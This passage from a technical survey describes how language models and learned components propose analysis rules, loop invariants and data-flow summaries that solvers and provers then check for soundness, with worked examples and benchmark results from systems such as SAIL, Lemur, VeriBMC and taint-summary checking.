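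On one of four small test programs, three runs with the model GPT-4o-mini produced 133, 153 and 272 program states, while the best hand-written fixed strategy produced 203. Fewer states mean fewer impossible behaviours, so the model's randomness made the result better than the fixed strategy in two runs and worse in one, but every run was sound.

### Learning where to be unsound

*Machine-Learning-Guided Selectively Unsound Static Analysis* (Heo, Oh and Yi, 2017) uses a model to determine where the analysis is sound. For each loop, the model determines whether the analyser summarises the loop soundly or treats it as running once. For each call to a library function whose code is unavailable, the model determines whether the analyser allows for any result or ignores the call.

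Heo and colleagues argue that a tool can hardly be sound, precise and fast on large programs at once, so realistic bug finders give up soundness. Existing tools did so uniformly, taking the same shortcut at every loop and every unknown call, which removes false alarms but also misses most of the bugs. They proposed taking the shortcut only where it is likely to be harmless, and tested this on 23 C programs with 138 known buffer overflows.

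| Treatment of loops and library calls | Real bugs found | False alarms | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed in full everywhere | 118 | 677 | 85% |
| Shortcut where the model predicts no harm | 96 | 266 | 73% |
| Shortcut everywhere | 33 | 104 | 76% |

In the paper's program-by-program results, the middle row has 100 bugs and 264 false alarms. The model found nearly three times as many bugs as the tools then in use, represented by the bottom row, with a slightly smaller share of false warnings. Compared with the top row, it found 22 fewer bugs but raised 411 fewer false alarms. On a second task, finding places where a program uses unchecked input as a text-formatting template, the full analysis found all 106 bugs with 276 false alarms, while the selective one found 92 with 27.

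Unlike LOUPE's, this model had to be trained on programs in which people had already located the bugs. Heo and colleagues called a loop harmless if treating it as running once removed false alarms and lost no real bug. Counting warnings cannot establish this, because a warning that the shortcut removes may be real. They trained only on harmless loops and had the analyser use the shortcut only on loops that looked similar. They reasoned that harmless loops resemble one another, while bugs arise in ways that are hard to foresee. A typical harmless loop scans a fixed piece of text until it reaches the end.

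The model did learn something useful. Taking the shortcut at random, but equally often, produced 267 false alarms on average, almost the same number as the model, but found only 79 bugs.

Heo and colleagues also argue that counting the missed bugs overstates the harm, because most share a cause with a bug that the analyser did report. In one program, a loop moves an index to a position that depends on user input, and the program then overwrites the character there. A second loop scans the same text for its end. Both accesses can overflow. The model misclassified the second loop as a harmless text scan, but a developer who fixes the first bug also fixes the second. But in four of the 23 programs, the selective analysis missed every bug that the full analysis had found, six in all, so a developer would have had no related warning to start from.

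The trade makes sense for a tool meant to find bugs that people have time to fix, but the tool cannot show that a program has no overflows. Even the full analysis could not show that, because it ignored some operations by design and dropped warnings it classed as unlikely. It missed 20 of the 138 bugs. Nothing checks the model's individual choices, and the number of missed bugs depends on how closely a new program resembles the training programs. Dropping a warning after the analysis leaves a record that someone can review, but an analyser that skips a loop may never produce the warning.

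### A model that writes part of the analyser

A model that only chooses precision settings is limited to rules that people have already written and shown to be sound. In a more ambitious design, the model writes new rules, and each rule must be proved sound before the analyser uses it.

For each kind of operation, an analyser has an abstract transformer, a rule that turns ranges for the inputs into a range for the result. For example, the transformer for 10 − 2x turns the range [0, 5] into [0, 10]. A transformer F for an operation f is sound if, for every range [l, u] and every x in that range, f(x) lies inside F([l, u]). Because this condition covers all inputs, once a transformer is proved sound, the analyser can apply it to any program without further checks.

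Gu, Singh and Singh (2026), in *SAIL*, used language models to write transformers for analysers of neural networks. Such an analyser might try to prove that no small change to an image's pixels can change how a network classifies it. It passes ranges through the network layer by layer, and needs a transformer for each activation function, the fixed curve that a network applies to a neuron's value. HardSigmoid, for example, is 0 up to x = −3, rises linearly as (x + 3)/6, and stays at 1 from x = 3. The DeepPoly domain gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, both as numbers and as linear functions of earlier neurons. Nobody had published a DeepPoly transformer for HardSigmoid that was sound for all inputs.

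SAIL works in rounds:

1. **Generation.** A language model receives a description of the function and the domain, the grammar of a small language for writing transformers, and two finished examples. It writes several candidates.
2. **Validation.** A parser looks for faults such as missing brackets, undefined names and mismatched types. A second model tries to repair them from the error messages, and SAIL discards candidates that stay broken.
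3. **Soundness check.** A tool called ProveSound turns the soundness condition into a logical formula for Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a formula. Z3 either proves that no input breaks the condition or returns a counterexample.
4. **Scoring.** If no candidate passes, SAIL measures how unsound each one is. It puts the least unsound candidate, with its counterexamples, into the next prompt.

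The score given to the model shows whether a change brought the candidate closer to passing, which a bare "fail" would not. For a sampled input x, SAIL adds up how far f(x) lies outside the candidate's bounds. Each upper bound U contributes max(0, f(x) − U), and each lower bound L contributes max(0, L − f(x)). SAIL then multiplies the total by a weight, which is larger where the function is steep. The candidate's score is the largest weighted total over all the sampled inputs in the counterexample ranges.

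One candidate from the model Llama 4 Maverick gave unsound bounds for ranges [l, u] that start below −3 and end above 3. It used the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the upper and the lower bound. For the range [−4, 4], the line is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 the line reaches only 0.875, while HardSigmoid is 1, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. Multiplying by the weight at that point, 0.1139, gives a weighted error of about 0.0142. Two other counterexample ranges gave 0.0190 and 0.0230, and the candidate's overall error is the largest of the three, 0.0230. For [−4, 4], a sound pair of bounds would be (x + 4)/7 above and (x + 3)/7 below.

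Sampling can miss violations, so a low cost doesn't prove that a candidate is sound. This is harmless because only the solver can accept a candidate, and a misleading cost just sends the search in a poor direction. Gu and colleagues prove that the search ends if every round lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. They set that amount at 0.0001, so a search starting from 0.0230 would need at most 230 such improvements. But the language model isn't guaranteed to find the next improvement, so SAIL limits the number of attempts and then falls back on a loose transformer that is certain to be sound. For HardSigmoid, the fallback returns the range from 0 to 1 whatever the input.

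An earlier version of the work, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), did not have the fallback. When its search ran out of attempts, it returned the best unsound candidate, marked as a failure. An analyser that ignored the mark would have produced false proofs.

In the experiments, SAIL never needed its fallback. GPT-5 wrote a sound HardSigmoid transformer without seeing any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed several rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more. Gu and colleagues measured precision as the share of correctly classified images for which the analyser could prove that no small change alters the classification. GPT-5's transformers matched the best hand-written ones wherever those existed. For HardTanh, both reached 95% on a network that reads handwritten digits and 85% on one that classifies small photographs. For functions without a hand-written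 transformer, the share ranged from 100% on some networks to 14% on one using ELU and 12% on one using HardSwish. A low share may mean that the bounds are loose or that small changes really can fool the network, but neither leads to a false proof.

The guarantee is weaker for ELU and another curved function, GELU. Z3's limits prevent ProveSound from verifying either, so Gu and colleagues checked those transformers by hand. The 2025 version describes GELU as monotonic (never falling as x rises), so it takes the numerical bounds from the two ends of the input range. But GELU dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75. For inputs from −2 to 0, the ends give bounds of about −0.05 and 0, which leave out the dip. A transformer that followed this description would be unsound, and an automatic checker able to handle GELU would have rejected it.

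### Searching only among sound answers

SAIL's model can write an unsound transformer, which the solver then has to detect. In *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026) instead construct a space that contains only sound transformers and search only within it.

One of their examples uses the octagon domain, which tracks limits on sums and differences of pairs of variables. Before the assignment x = x − y, the analyser has established that x ≤ 10, y ≥ 1 and x − y ≤ −1. The third fact gives the best upper bound for the new x, which is −1. But ELINA, a leading library for such analyses, saves time by using only the separate ranges of x and y, which give 10 − 1 = 9. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the program's assertion that x ≤ 0. In general, finding the best bound requires solving an optimisation problem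 for each pair of variables, which is slow.

A single parameter λ between 0 and 1 is enough to illustrate the alternative. Both bounds are valid, so any mixture of them is valid too:

new x ≤ (1 − λ) · 9 + λ · (−1) = 9 − 10λ.

At λ = 0 this is ELINA's bound, and at λ = 1 it is the best one. A search can start at 0 and follow the slope towards 1. If it stops early at λ = 0.6, the bound is 3, which is looser than necessary but still correct.

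The actual method builds a space with more parameters and analyses some sequences of assignments together, preserving relations that would be lost by analysing them one at a time. It reached the most precise results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods, and it uses ELINA's standard transformers for operations it does not support. Gomber and colleagues use numerical optimisation rather than a trained model, but a model could guide the same search with no more risk. Safety depends instead on the code that constructs the space, since an error there could make every answer in it wrong.

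### Learning rules from examples, then proving them

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses* (Wang, Sung and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learns rules from labelled code for an analyser that looks for leaks through power consumption. A chip's power use can depend on the values it handles, so cryptographic software hides each secret bit by combining it with a random one, usually with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The result key ⊕ r reveals nothing about the key if r is random.

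Under the learned rule, a ⊕ b is safe when b is uniformly random and no random input contributes to both sides. Without the second condition, the rule would wrongly accept (r ⊕ key) ⊕ (r ⊕ c), where c is another bit of the program's data. Both halves are random, but r cancels out and leaves key ⊕ c, which can leak the key.

The learner builds a decision tree that classifies each intermediate value as uniformly random, independent of the secret, or unknown. The analyser treats "unknown" as a possible leak. Rules that fit all the training examples may still be wrong for other programs, so a prover checks each one against a set of proof rules that Wang and colleagues collected from published research. If the prover cannot justify a rule, it returns a counterexample and the learner tries again. In their worked example, this took 11 rounds and 27 counterexamples. The number of labels in the training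 code affects only the analyser's precision, because the analyser uses only proven rules.

On 568 C programs totalling about 2.7 million lines, the learned analyser was as accurate as two hand-made ones and ran 300 and 900 times faster on average. On some programs, one of the hand-made tools took more than 45 minutes, while the learned one took less than five seconds. The established proof rules could not have served as the analyser, because applying them repeatedly may be very slow or never finish. They are used only once, to justify the learned rules before anyone runs the analyser. They are also part of the trusted base, so if one were wrong, the prover could accept a learned rule that misses leaks in every program the analyser examines.

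## Loop invariants guessed by a model and checked by a solver

Once a prover has verified an analysis rule, the analyser can apply it to every program. But a proof about a loop usually needs an invariant specific to that loop, so a tool has to find and check a new one each time. A loop invariant is a statement about the program's variables that is true whenever execution reaches the top of the loop. The range [0, 100] for i in the report's first example was a simple one. Language models can propose more varied invariants, including equations between variables and statements joined by "or".

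### One loop, several guesses

```
1  x = 0
2  y = 0
3  while x < 10:
4      x = x + 1
5      y = y + 2
6  assert y == 20
```

To prove the assertion on line 6, a tool can look for a statement I that meets three conditions:

1. Entry: I is true when execution first reaches line 3.
2. Preservation: if I is true and x < 10, then I is still true after one pass through the body.
3. Sufficiency: if I is true and x ≥ 10, so that the loop has ended, then y = 20.

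If I meets the first two conditions, it is an inductive invariant, meaning that it stays true after any number of passes through the loop. An analyser uses the same two conditions to test a suggested range. No algorithm can find a sufficient invariant for every loop, but checking a proposed one is often routine.

An SMT solver, the kind of program SAIL used to verify its transformers, usually does the checking. To check preservation, the solver looks for a counterexample, here values of x and y that satisfy I and x < 10 before a pass through the loop but violate I after it. The condition holds if none exists. If the solver runs out of time, a sound checker rejects the invariant.

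| Candidate | Entry | Preservation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x | Holds | Holds | Fails at x = 11, y = 22 |
| y = 2x and x ≤ 10 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| y ≤ 20 | Holds | Fails at x = 0, y = 20 | Fails at x = 10, y = 0 |
| All three together | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Each pass adds 2 to both sides of y = 2x, so the equation still holds. But the equation alone doesn't determine the value of x when the loop ends, because it allows x = 11, which the program never reaches. With x ≤ 10 as well, x must be exactly 10 when the loop ends, so y is 20.

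The statement y ≤ 20 is true in every real execution, but it fails when checked alone because the solver may start a pass from x = 0 and y = 20, which makes y 22. It passes when checked together with the other two statements, because if y = 2x and x < 10, then y is at most 18 before the pass and at most 20 after it. A checker that tests guesses one at a time can therefore reject a true statement.

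### Keeping the good parts of a wrong guess

A proposer often mixes right and wrong statements. Houdini, an algorithm older than language models, keeps the right ones. Flanagan and Leino designed it for a Java checker that required annotations few programmers wanted to write (*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, 2000). It generates many candidate annotations by simple rules, such as comparing each numeric field with other fields and with −1, 0 and 1. It then runs the checker repeatedly and deletes every candidate that the checker refutes.

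Suppose a model proposes five statements for the loop above, all of them true at entry:

| Round | Statements assumed before a pass | Deleted | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y = 2x, x ≤ 10, y ≤ 20, x ≤ 5, y ≤ 12 | x ≤ 5 | x = 5, y = 10 |
| 2 | y = 2x, x ≤ 10, y ≤ 20, y ≤ 12 | y ≤ 12 | x = 6, y = 12 |
| 3 | y = 2x, x ≤ 10, y ≤ 20 | None | None |

In round 1, y ≤ 12 survives only because the checker also assumes x ≤ 5. Once Houdini deletes x ≤ 5, it has to test the remaining guesses again. Each round except the last deletes at least one guess, so n guesses need at most n + 1 rounds. Flanagan and Leino report that the surviving set is the only maximal valid one, so Houdini never deletes a guess that could have stayed.

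The method made the checker much more usable, cutting warnings from 56 to 11 on a 500-line program and from 1,250 to 545 on an 11,000-line email client. The checker was unsound by design, so these runs could still miss bugs. With a sound checker, every surviving statement is an invariant.

Houdini also works well with language models. *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) found that models are better at producing the parts of an invariant than the whole invariant. Its tool, Loopy, collects the parts from many answers and uses Houdini to remove the wrong ones.

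### Proof before assumption

Houdini assumes the guessed invariants at the start of a pass and must then prove them at the end of the pass, as in any proof by induction. It may use them to prove anything else only after the whole set has passed this check.

This order is essential because a verifier can prove anything from a false assumption. It stops following any execution that violates an assumption. Suppose a model guesses x < 0 for the loop above and the tool assumes this without proof. No execution then gets past line 3 to reach the assertion, so the verifier finds no violation, and it would find none if the assertion were y = 21 instead.

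Flanagan and Leino describe how wrong guesses could survive when the checker cannot see a library's code. If their tool, Houdini, guessed both that a library function's result is negative and that it is not, the checker could refute neither guess. It would then treat the function as never returning and skip all the code after the call. They therefore allowed only guesses that cannot contradict each other, such as "the result is at least 0". That guess is still wrong for a library function that returns −1, so the tool can miss bugs. They accepted this in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

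### Lemur's rules

*Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) turned the required order into formal rules for combining a language model with a verifier. The verifier takes a program, an optional assumption and a property, and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Lemur keeps a list of goals that begins with the property the user wants to prove. In the table, p is the current goal and q is a guess from the model.

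| Rule | When it applies | What Lemur does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The verifier cannot settle p | Assumes q for the time being |
| Repair | q does not help to prove p, or q is false | Asks the model for a stronger or corrected guess |
| Decide | The verifier proves p under the assumption q | Drops the assumption and makes q the next goal |
| Backtrack | The verifier cannot prove the latest goal | Returns to the goal before it and tries another guess |
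| Success 1 | The verifier proves the latest goal with no assumption | Reports that the user's property holds |
| Success 2 | p follows from q and also from "not q" | Reports that the user's property holds |
| Fail | The verifier finds a violation of the user's property | Reports that the property does not hold |

Decide enforces the order. A useful guess becomes a debt that Lemur must pay before it can report success.

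One example in the Lemur paper is a loop that starts with x = 0 and adds 4 on each pass. The goal is to prove that x is never 30. In a 2023 software verification competition, 19 of the 24 tools failed on a similar task. Suppose the model first guesses that x is even, which is true but does not exclude 30. When asked to repair the guess, it proposes that x is a multiple of 4, which does exclude 30. Lemur then makes this guess the next goal, and the verifier can prove it because adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another multiple of 4. The guess stays true even when x, a 32-bit number, overflows and wraps round to 0.

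Success 2 can use a guess that is false in some executions. Suppose an input n never changes and the model guesses n > 0. The verifier can prove the goal twice, once assuming n > 0 and once assuming the opposite. But the guess q must be stable, meaning that within any one execution it is either true every time the program reaches the line where it is assumed or false every time. If q were true on the first pass and false on the second, assuming q would end the execution at the second pass, and assuming "not q" would end it at the first. Both proofs would then miss an error on the third pass.

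Wu and colleagues prove that both of Lemur's verdicts are correct if the verifier is sound. A violation found under an assumption is real, since assumptions only remove executions. Wu and colleagues make sure Lemur stops by limiting the number of guesses per goal and requiring each new goal to concern an earlier line of the program. If Lemur runs out of guesses, it returns "unknown".

With GPT-4 as the proposer, Lemur solved 107 of 133 small programs with one loop each, compared with 68 for the verifier ESBMC on its own and 92 for Code2Inv, a neural network trained to propose invariants. A second test used 47 competition tasks that neither ESBMC nor another leading verifier, UAutomizer, could solve in ten minutes. Lemur solved 25 of these within 15 minutes, and each verifier solved one. The two verifiers were bound to score badly on tasks chosen this way, so the result shows that a model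 can help them solve more tasks, but not how many more among ordinary ones.

GPT often gave a correct formula with a slightly wrong line number, which makes the formula useless to a verifier. Wu and colleagues instead put labelled placeholders in the code and asked for invariants there.

### Replacing the loop in ESBMC

ESBMC is a bounded model checker. It normally unrolls a loop a fixed number of times and searches for an error within that many passes. This finds bugs well but cannot prove a loop correct if it has no known limit. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, removed the loop instead. A language model annotates each loop with candidate invariants, and a theorem prover called Vampire tries to prove entry and preservation for each. ESBMC discards the candidates that Vampire cannot prove and replaces the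 loop with what remains. The example program would become:

```
x, y = any whole numbers
assume y == 2*x           # proved invariant
assume x <= 10            # proved invariant
assume x >= 10            # the loop has ended
assert y == 20
```

A solver can immediately determine whether this loop-free program is correct. If Vampire had proved only y = 2x, ESBMC would report a violation at x = 11 and y = 22, which the original program cannot reach. The replacement is an over-approximation, so Pirzada and colleagues rely on it to prove programs correct but not to report errors.

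Vampire proves candidates one at a time, and may use those it has already proved to prove later ones. It would reject y ≤ 20 at first and accept it once y = 2x was available. This method can still miss statements that depend on each other. If a loop's body swaps x and y, then x ≥ 0 holds after a pass only if y ≥ 0 held before it, and vice versa. Houdini would keep both statements, but a prover that checks them one at a time would accept neither. This loses only precision, because neither method accepts a false invariant.

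### Systems and results in 2026

A newer pipeline built on ESBMC, VeriBMC, calls a language model only as a last resort. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, first run ESBMC alone, then test every simple comparison between two variables or between a variable and a constant. If that fails, a model running on the user's own machine proposes an invariant. One example is this program:

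```
x = 1
y = any whole number
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
assert y < 10
```

The model may propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The first part is wrong because y can start with any value. VeriBMC tests the parts separately and keeps the second, which completes the proof because x is at least 11 when the loop ends, so y is at most 0. Testing each part alone is cruder than Houdini and would reject a statement like y ≤ 20. VeriBMC tests the whole proposal first, so it rejects fewer such statements.

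With its best model, VeriBMC solved 431 of 499 problems. CPAchecker, the best of the verifiers without a learned component, solved 282, and ESBMC alone solved 145. The 431 is from the best of three runs, and the other two reached 428. Across all its models and settings, VeriBMC solved 437 problems, 189 of which needed no language model. The conventional stages matter more for weak models, raising the total for the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 307 to 342.

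For 14 of the 431 problems, the proof works only if C's integers have no upper limit. C's integers do have a limit, so those proofs might not hold for the compiled program. This gap comes from the trusted base, not the language model. ESBMC can model fixed-width integers exactly, but Pirzada and colleagues counted these 14 problems as solved for consistency with the rival tools, which assume unbounded integers.

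LORIS, by contrast, looks for the flaw in the model's reasoning. As described in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), it prompts the model to explain why its invariants should be enough. A second prompt translates the explanation into logical steps, and a solver checks each one. In the paper's example, a loop ends when j > m, and the model infers that j = m + 1. The solver rejects this step because j could be larger. Given this feedback, the model adds the missing invariant j ≤ m + 1, which plays the same role as x ≤ 10 above. A mistranslated step can waste a round but cannot cause a false proof, because the analyser Frama-C still has to verify the final invariants. LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs, and 47 of 50 in a separate set that involves multiplying variables together.

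In *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model builds an invariant as a sequence of smaller statements, and the proof of each may use the earlier ones. If the model's attempt fails, a decision-tree learner proposes the next statement from the counterexamples so far. The learner is also untrusted, so the same solver checks its statements. LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear problems and 47 of 50 nonlinear ones. This was at least 86 more linear problems and 27 more nonlinear ones than any tool in the comparison that didn't use a language model. With a much smaller model, LimICE still solved 326 of the linear problems.

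Loops that behave differently in different phases are harder, because the invariant must describe each phase. In *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built CLOVER, which queries the model about one branch of the loop at a time and joins the answers with "or". Every counterexample satisfies the conditions of exactly one branch, so CLOVER repairs that branch's part and keeps the rest. It solved 35 of 54 such problems, while the best other tool that uses a language model solved 29 and the best traditional tool solved 22.

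All these systems mainly prove the absence of errors. HornCraft, presented in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* (Jiang, 2026), also uses guesses to prove that an error can occur. One of its examples fails only after 1,000 passes through a loop, so finding the error step by step is laborious. The model proposes a shortcut that covers the first 500 passes at once, adding 500 to i and 1,000 to x. It also supplies formulas for the values in between, so that a solver can confirm that every jump the shortcut allows matches a real run. The shortcut may leave out some real runs, as long as it includes no impossible ones. For an invariant, the solver must instead check that no real state is left out, and including impossible states is allowed.

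Jiang tested HornCraft on 260 problems that Spacer, an established solver, had failed to settle in 30 minutes. HornCraft settled 228 of them. It proved that 42 contained a reachable error, compared with 22 when Jiang turned the shortcuts off.

| System | Problems | Solved | Best result without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriBMC | Mixed C programs | 431 of 499 | 282 |
| LimICE | Linear | 349 of 367 | At most 263 |
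| LimICE | Nonlinear | 47 of 50 | At most 20 |
| CLOVER | Loops with several phases | 35 of 54 | 22 |
| HornCraft | Problems that defeated Spacer | 228 of 260 | None for Spacer, by selection |

The rows cover different problems and time limits, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they show a consistent and large gain over conventional tools on small programs full of arithmetic. Most of VeriBMC's test programs have a single loop over integers. Its problems are also public, and Pirzada and colleagues think the models had probably seen some of them, with their invariants, in training. This could make the solved counts a poor guide to performance on new programs, but the proofs would still be valid, because a remembered invariant has to pass the same checks as a new one. Those checks cover only the property the user wrote down, and a model may exploit that property if it is too weak.

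### When the network is the proof

Invariants prove safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. For the first loop, they show that y is 20 if the loop ends, but not that it ends. Termination is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. A tool can prove it with a ranking function, such as 10 − x for this loop. This quantity falls by 1 on each pass and never drops below 0, because x ≤ 10, so the loop must end.

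A language model writes a ranking function or invariant as a formula, whereas *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network as the ranking function. The paper verifies hardware designs, such as a buffer that must keep returning to both full and empty. A monitor runs beside the design and accepts an execution as a violation only if the monitor enters certain marked states infinitely often. The network assigns a number to each combined state of design and monitor. If that number never rises, and falls whenever the monitor leaves a marked state, then the monitor can visit those states only finitely often and no violation exists.

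The network learns from random executions, and success on those doesn't prove that it works on others. The tool therefore converts the trained network to whole-number arithmetic and uses a solver to check whether any single step of the design breaks the conditions. Rounding during the conversion could make a correct network incorrect, so the solver has to check the converted version. If the solver finds a step that breaks the conditions, the tool adds it to the training data and tries again. For any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more of the 194 tasks than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than ABC, an academic tool.

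The next version, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, handles safety as well. The network V comes with a threshold κ, and the states with V ≤ κ form the invariant. The solver checks two conditions:

- V(s) ≤ κ for every starting state s.
- If V(s) ≤ κ and the design can step from s to s′, then V(s′) ≤ V(s), and V(s′) ≤ V(s) − 1 if s is marked.

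The second condition covers both preservation and progress. A step cannot raise V, so it stays within the invariant, and V can fall only finitely many times because it takes only finitely many values.

This method was faster than the best competing tool on 61% of tasks that combine safety and liveness. It gave no improvement on pure safety tasks, 80% of which the conventional tools already finished in under a second. If training fails, the tool enlarges the network up to a preset limit and then stops. The user then has no proof, but this is not evidence that the design is faulty.

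### The time cost of a wrong guess

A sound checker stops a wrong invariant from causing a wrong verdict, but generating and testing that invariant still takes time. In VeriBMC's experiments, 65% of the problems that the model solved needed only one round of guessing, while the slowest took 171. Correct invariants can waste time too. For example, x ≥ 0 is true of the first loop but doesn't help prove y = 20.

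*Quokka* (2025) judges invariants by speed as well as correctness. It measures whether a model's invariants let UAutomizer finish sooner than it does unaided, using a benchmark of 866 competition tasks. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) uses a similar test, but its main speed figures leave out the model's response time. That is reasonable for comparing models, but users have to wait for the model too.

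The theory of algorithms with predictions has two measures for this kind of design. Consistency is how well an algorithm performs when the prediction is right, and robustness is how badly it can perform when the prediction is arbitrarily wrong. Both are usually ratios, so a 2-robust algorithm performs at most twice as badly as the chosen standard of comparison, whatever the prediction.

A verifier can have both guarantees if it divides its time. Let G be the time the guided route needs, including the model's, and B the time an ordinary verifier needs alone. The tool gives each route a slice of s seconds in turn, starting with the guided one, and stops at the first verdict. If the guided route finishes first, the ordinary verifier has used less than G seconds, so the total is below 2G. If the ordinary verifier finishes first, the guided route has used at most B + s seconds, so the total is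 at most 2B + s. Therefore

total time ≤ min(2G, 2B + s).

The first bound gives consistency relative to the guided route, and the second gives robustness relative to the ordinary verifier. With short slices, even the worst guesses only about double the ordinary verifier's time. If the ordinary verifier would never finish, a good guess still gives an answer within 2G. The argument requires that the tool can pause each route without losing progress. Both routes must also be sound, so that the first verdict is correct whichever route gives it.

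The slices can be unequal. If the guided route gets a share λ of the time, the total time is about G/λ or B/(1 − λ), whichever is smaller. The table assumes very short slices and an ordinary verifier that needs 60 seconds.

| Share for the guided route | Useless guess | Good guess that needs 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 10% | 67 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 50% | 120 seconds | 10 seconds |
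| 90% | 600 seconds | 6 seconds |

Giving the model a larger share of the time improves consistency but reduces robustness. Even a slowdown of at most twofold can prevent the user from getting a result before a deadline. If the limit is 600 seconds and the ordinary verifier needs 400, dividing the time equally between the model and the verifier could delay the answer to 800 seconds.

*Not All Invariants Are Equal* describes a design that runs the two routes in parallel and takes the first result. With enough processors and memory, the user waits no longer than with the ordinary verifier alone, but the design may use twice as much computation.

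Most of the other systems give no such bound, because they work in sequence. LORIS's published algorithm repeats until it finds a sufficient invariant. If the assertion is false, no such invariant exists, and the algorithm runs forever unless someone adds a time limit. Lemur always stops, but by default it limits each call to the verifier to 30 seconds. It may therefore miss a problem that the verifier could solve alone in five minutes, and it may try many guesses and sub-goals before it answers "unknown". VeriBMC and HornCraft run a conventional verifier first, then use the model until a fixed budget runs out. Problems that the conventional verifier solves quickly are still solved. For the rest, the budget limits the wait, but the user may not get an answer that the conventional verifier would have found with more time.

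## Summaries of data flow guessed by a model and proved sound

A loop invariant describes every pass through a loop at once. Analysers of large programs need similar descriptions of whole methods, the named pieces of code that other parts of a program call, so that they don't have to reanalyse a method at every call. Language models can guess these descriptions too, but the checker has to prove that whatever each guess leaves out cannot happen.

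### Following data from source to sink

Taint analysis determines whether data from one place in a program, the source, can reach another, the sink. The source might be a call that fetches a password, and the sink might be a function that writes to a log file. The analyser marks the source's data as tainted and follows the mark through assignments, calls and memory. To prove that no password reaches the log, it has to account for every route the data could take.

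Data can take a great many routes through a large program. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, note that even a "hello world" program in Java can depend on 3,000 classes, and that precise analyses of large applications need hours and tens of gigabytes of memory. Tools therefore rely on summaries. A method's summary lists which of its inputs can flow to which of its outputs, regardless of the caller. The analyser applies this summary at each call instead of analysing the method's code again.

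A method that decodes a block of data and logs the result may contain thousands of statements, but its summary is a single flow from the data to the log. Computing this summary by tracing the data through the method can take minutes. Someone who has read the method's documentation can often write it immediately, and several taint analysers accept such hand-written summaries without verifying them. Kishor and colleagues have a language model write the summary, and they verify it.

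### Too many flows or too few

Their running example, simplified here from the programming language Go, handles a web request:

```
1  ProcessReq(log, req):
2      body = parseReq(req)        # a long, complicated parser
3      if body is empty:
4          return error "failed to parse req"
5      logReq(log, body, req)
6      return nil                  # no error
7
8  logReq(log, body, req):
9      in a new thread: log.Write(req.Host + body)
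```

Both log and req are pointers, which hold the memory addresses of the caller's objects. `ProcessReq` could change those objects, so each counts as an output as well as an input. The return value, ret, is a third output. Leaving aside flows from an object to itself, four flows are possible (req → log, req → ret, log → req and log → ret), but only req → log occurs.

| Summary | Error | Effect on an analysis that uses it |
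|---|---|---|
| req → log | None | Correct |
| req → log, req → ret | One flow too many | Sound, but may raise a false alarm if the caller prints ret |
| All four flows | Three too many | Sound, with more possible false alarms |
| No flows | One too few | Misses a password that travels from the request into the log |
| req → ret | One too many, one too few | Misses the same leak and may also raise a false alarm |

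A checker can accept a summary that includes extra flows, but it must reject any summary that omits a real one. Let T be the set of all possible flows, S the guessed summary and F the flows that can really occur. The guess is sound if S contains all of F. The checker computes T − S, the flows that the summary omits. If it can show that none of these is in F, then S contains all of F, because F lies inside T. The checker doesn't have to compute F or test the flows in S.

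Every flow that the model leaves out must therefore be proved absent. The all-to-all summary T leaves out no flows, so it passes automatically. By the paper's own definition, a more precise summary leaves more flows to rule out; the abstract incorrectly states that it leaves fewer.

### Checking the example

For `ProcessReq`, the model proposes only the flow req → log, so the checker must rule out the other three. It first tries three analyses that need little computation.

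| Analysis | What it can rule out | Flows still to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | req → ret, log → req, log → ret |
| Types | Flows into an input that Go passes as a copy | req → ret, log → req, log → ret |
| Immutability | Flows into memory that the method never writes to, or into a constant return value | log → req |
| Reads | Flows out of an input that the method never reads | log → req |

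The type analysis removes no flows because `req` is a pointer. The immutability analysis removes both flows into `ret`, which is always either `nil` or a fixed error message. It also uses a pointer analysis to work out which variables may refer to the same memory. The pointer analysis is imprecise and wrongly indicates that the parser may write to `req`, so the flow `log → req` remains. The third analysis cannot remove this flow either, because `logReq` uses the log.

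The checker now traces how data moves through the body of `ProcessReq`, but not through the methods it calls. It finds, for example, that `req` goes into `parseReq` and that the result goes into `logReq` as `body`. It then looks for summaries of the two called methods that would keep `log` from reaching `req`. It prefers the summaries that allow the most flows, because each flow allowed is one fewer to rule out later.

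A Max-SAT solver finds them. This is a program that must satisfy a set of hard constraints and then satisfies as many soft ones as possible. Write link(u, v) for "data can move directly from u to v" and reach(a, v) for "data from input a can get to v". The hard constraints are:

- link(u, v) is true for every movement found in the method's own body.
- reach(a, a) is true for every input a.
- If reach(a, u) and link(u, v) are true, so is reach(a, v).
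- reach(a, b) is false for every flow a → b still to rule out.

The soft constraints set link(u, v) to true for every possible flow inside a called method. All calls to the same method share these variables, so the resulting summary has to suit every call.

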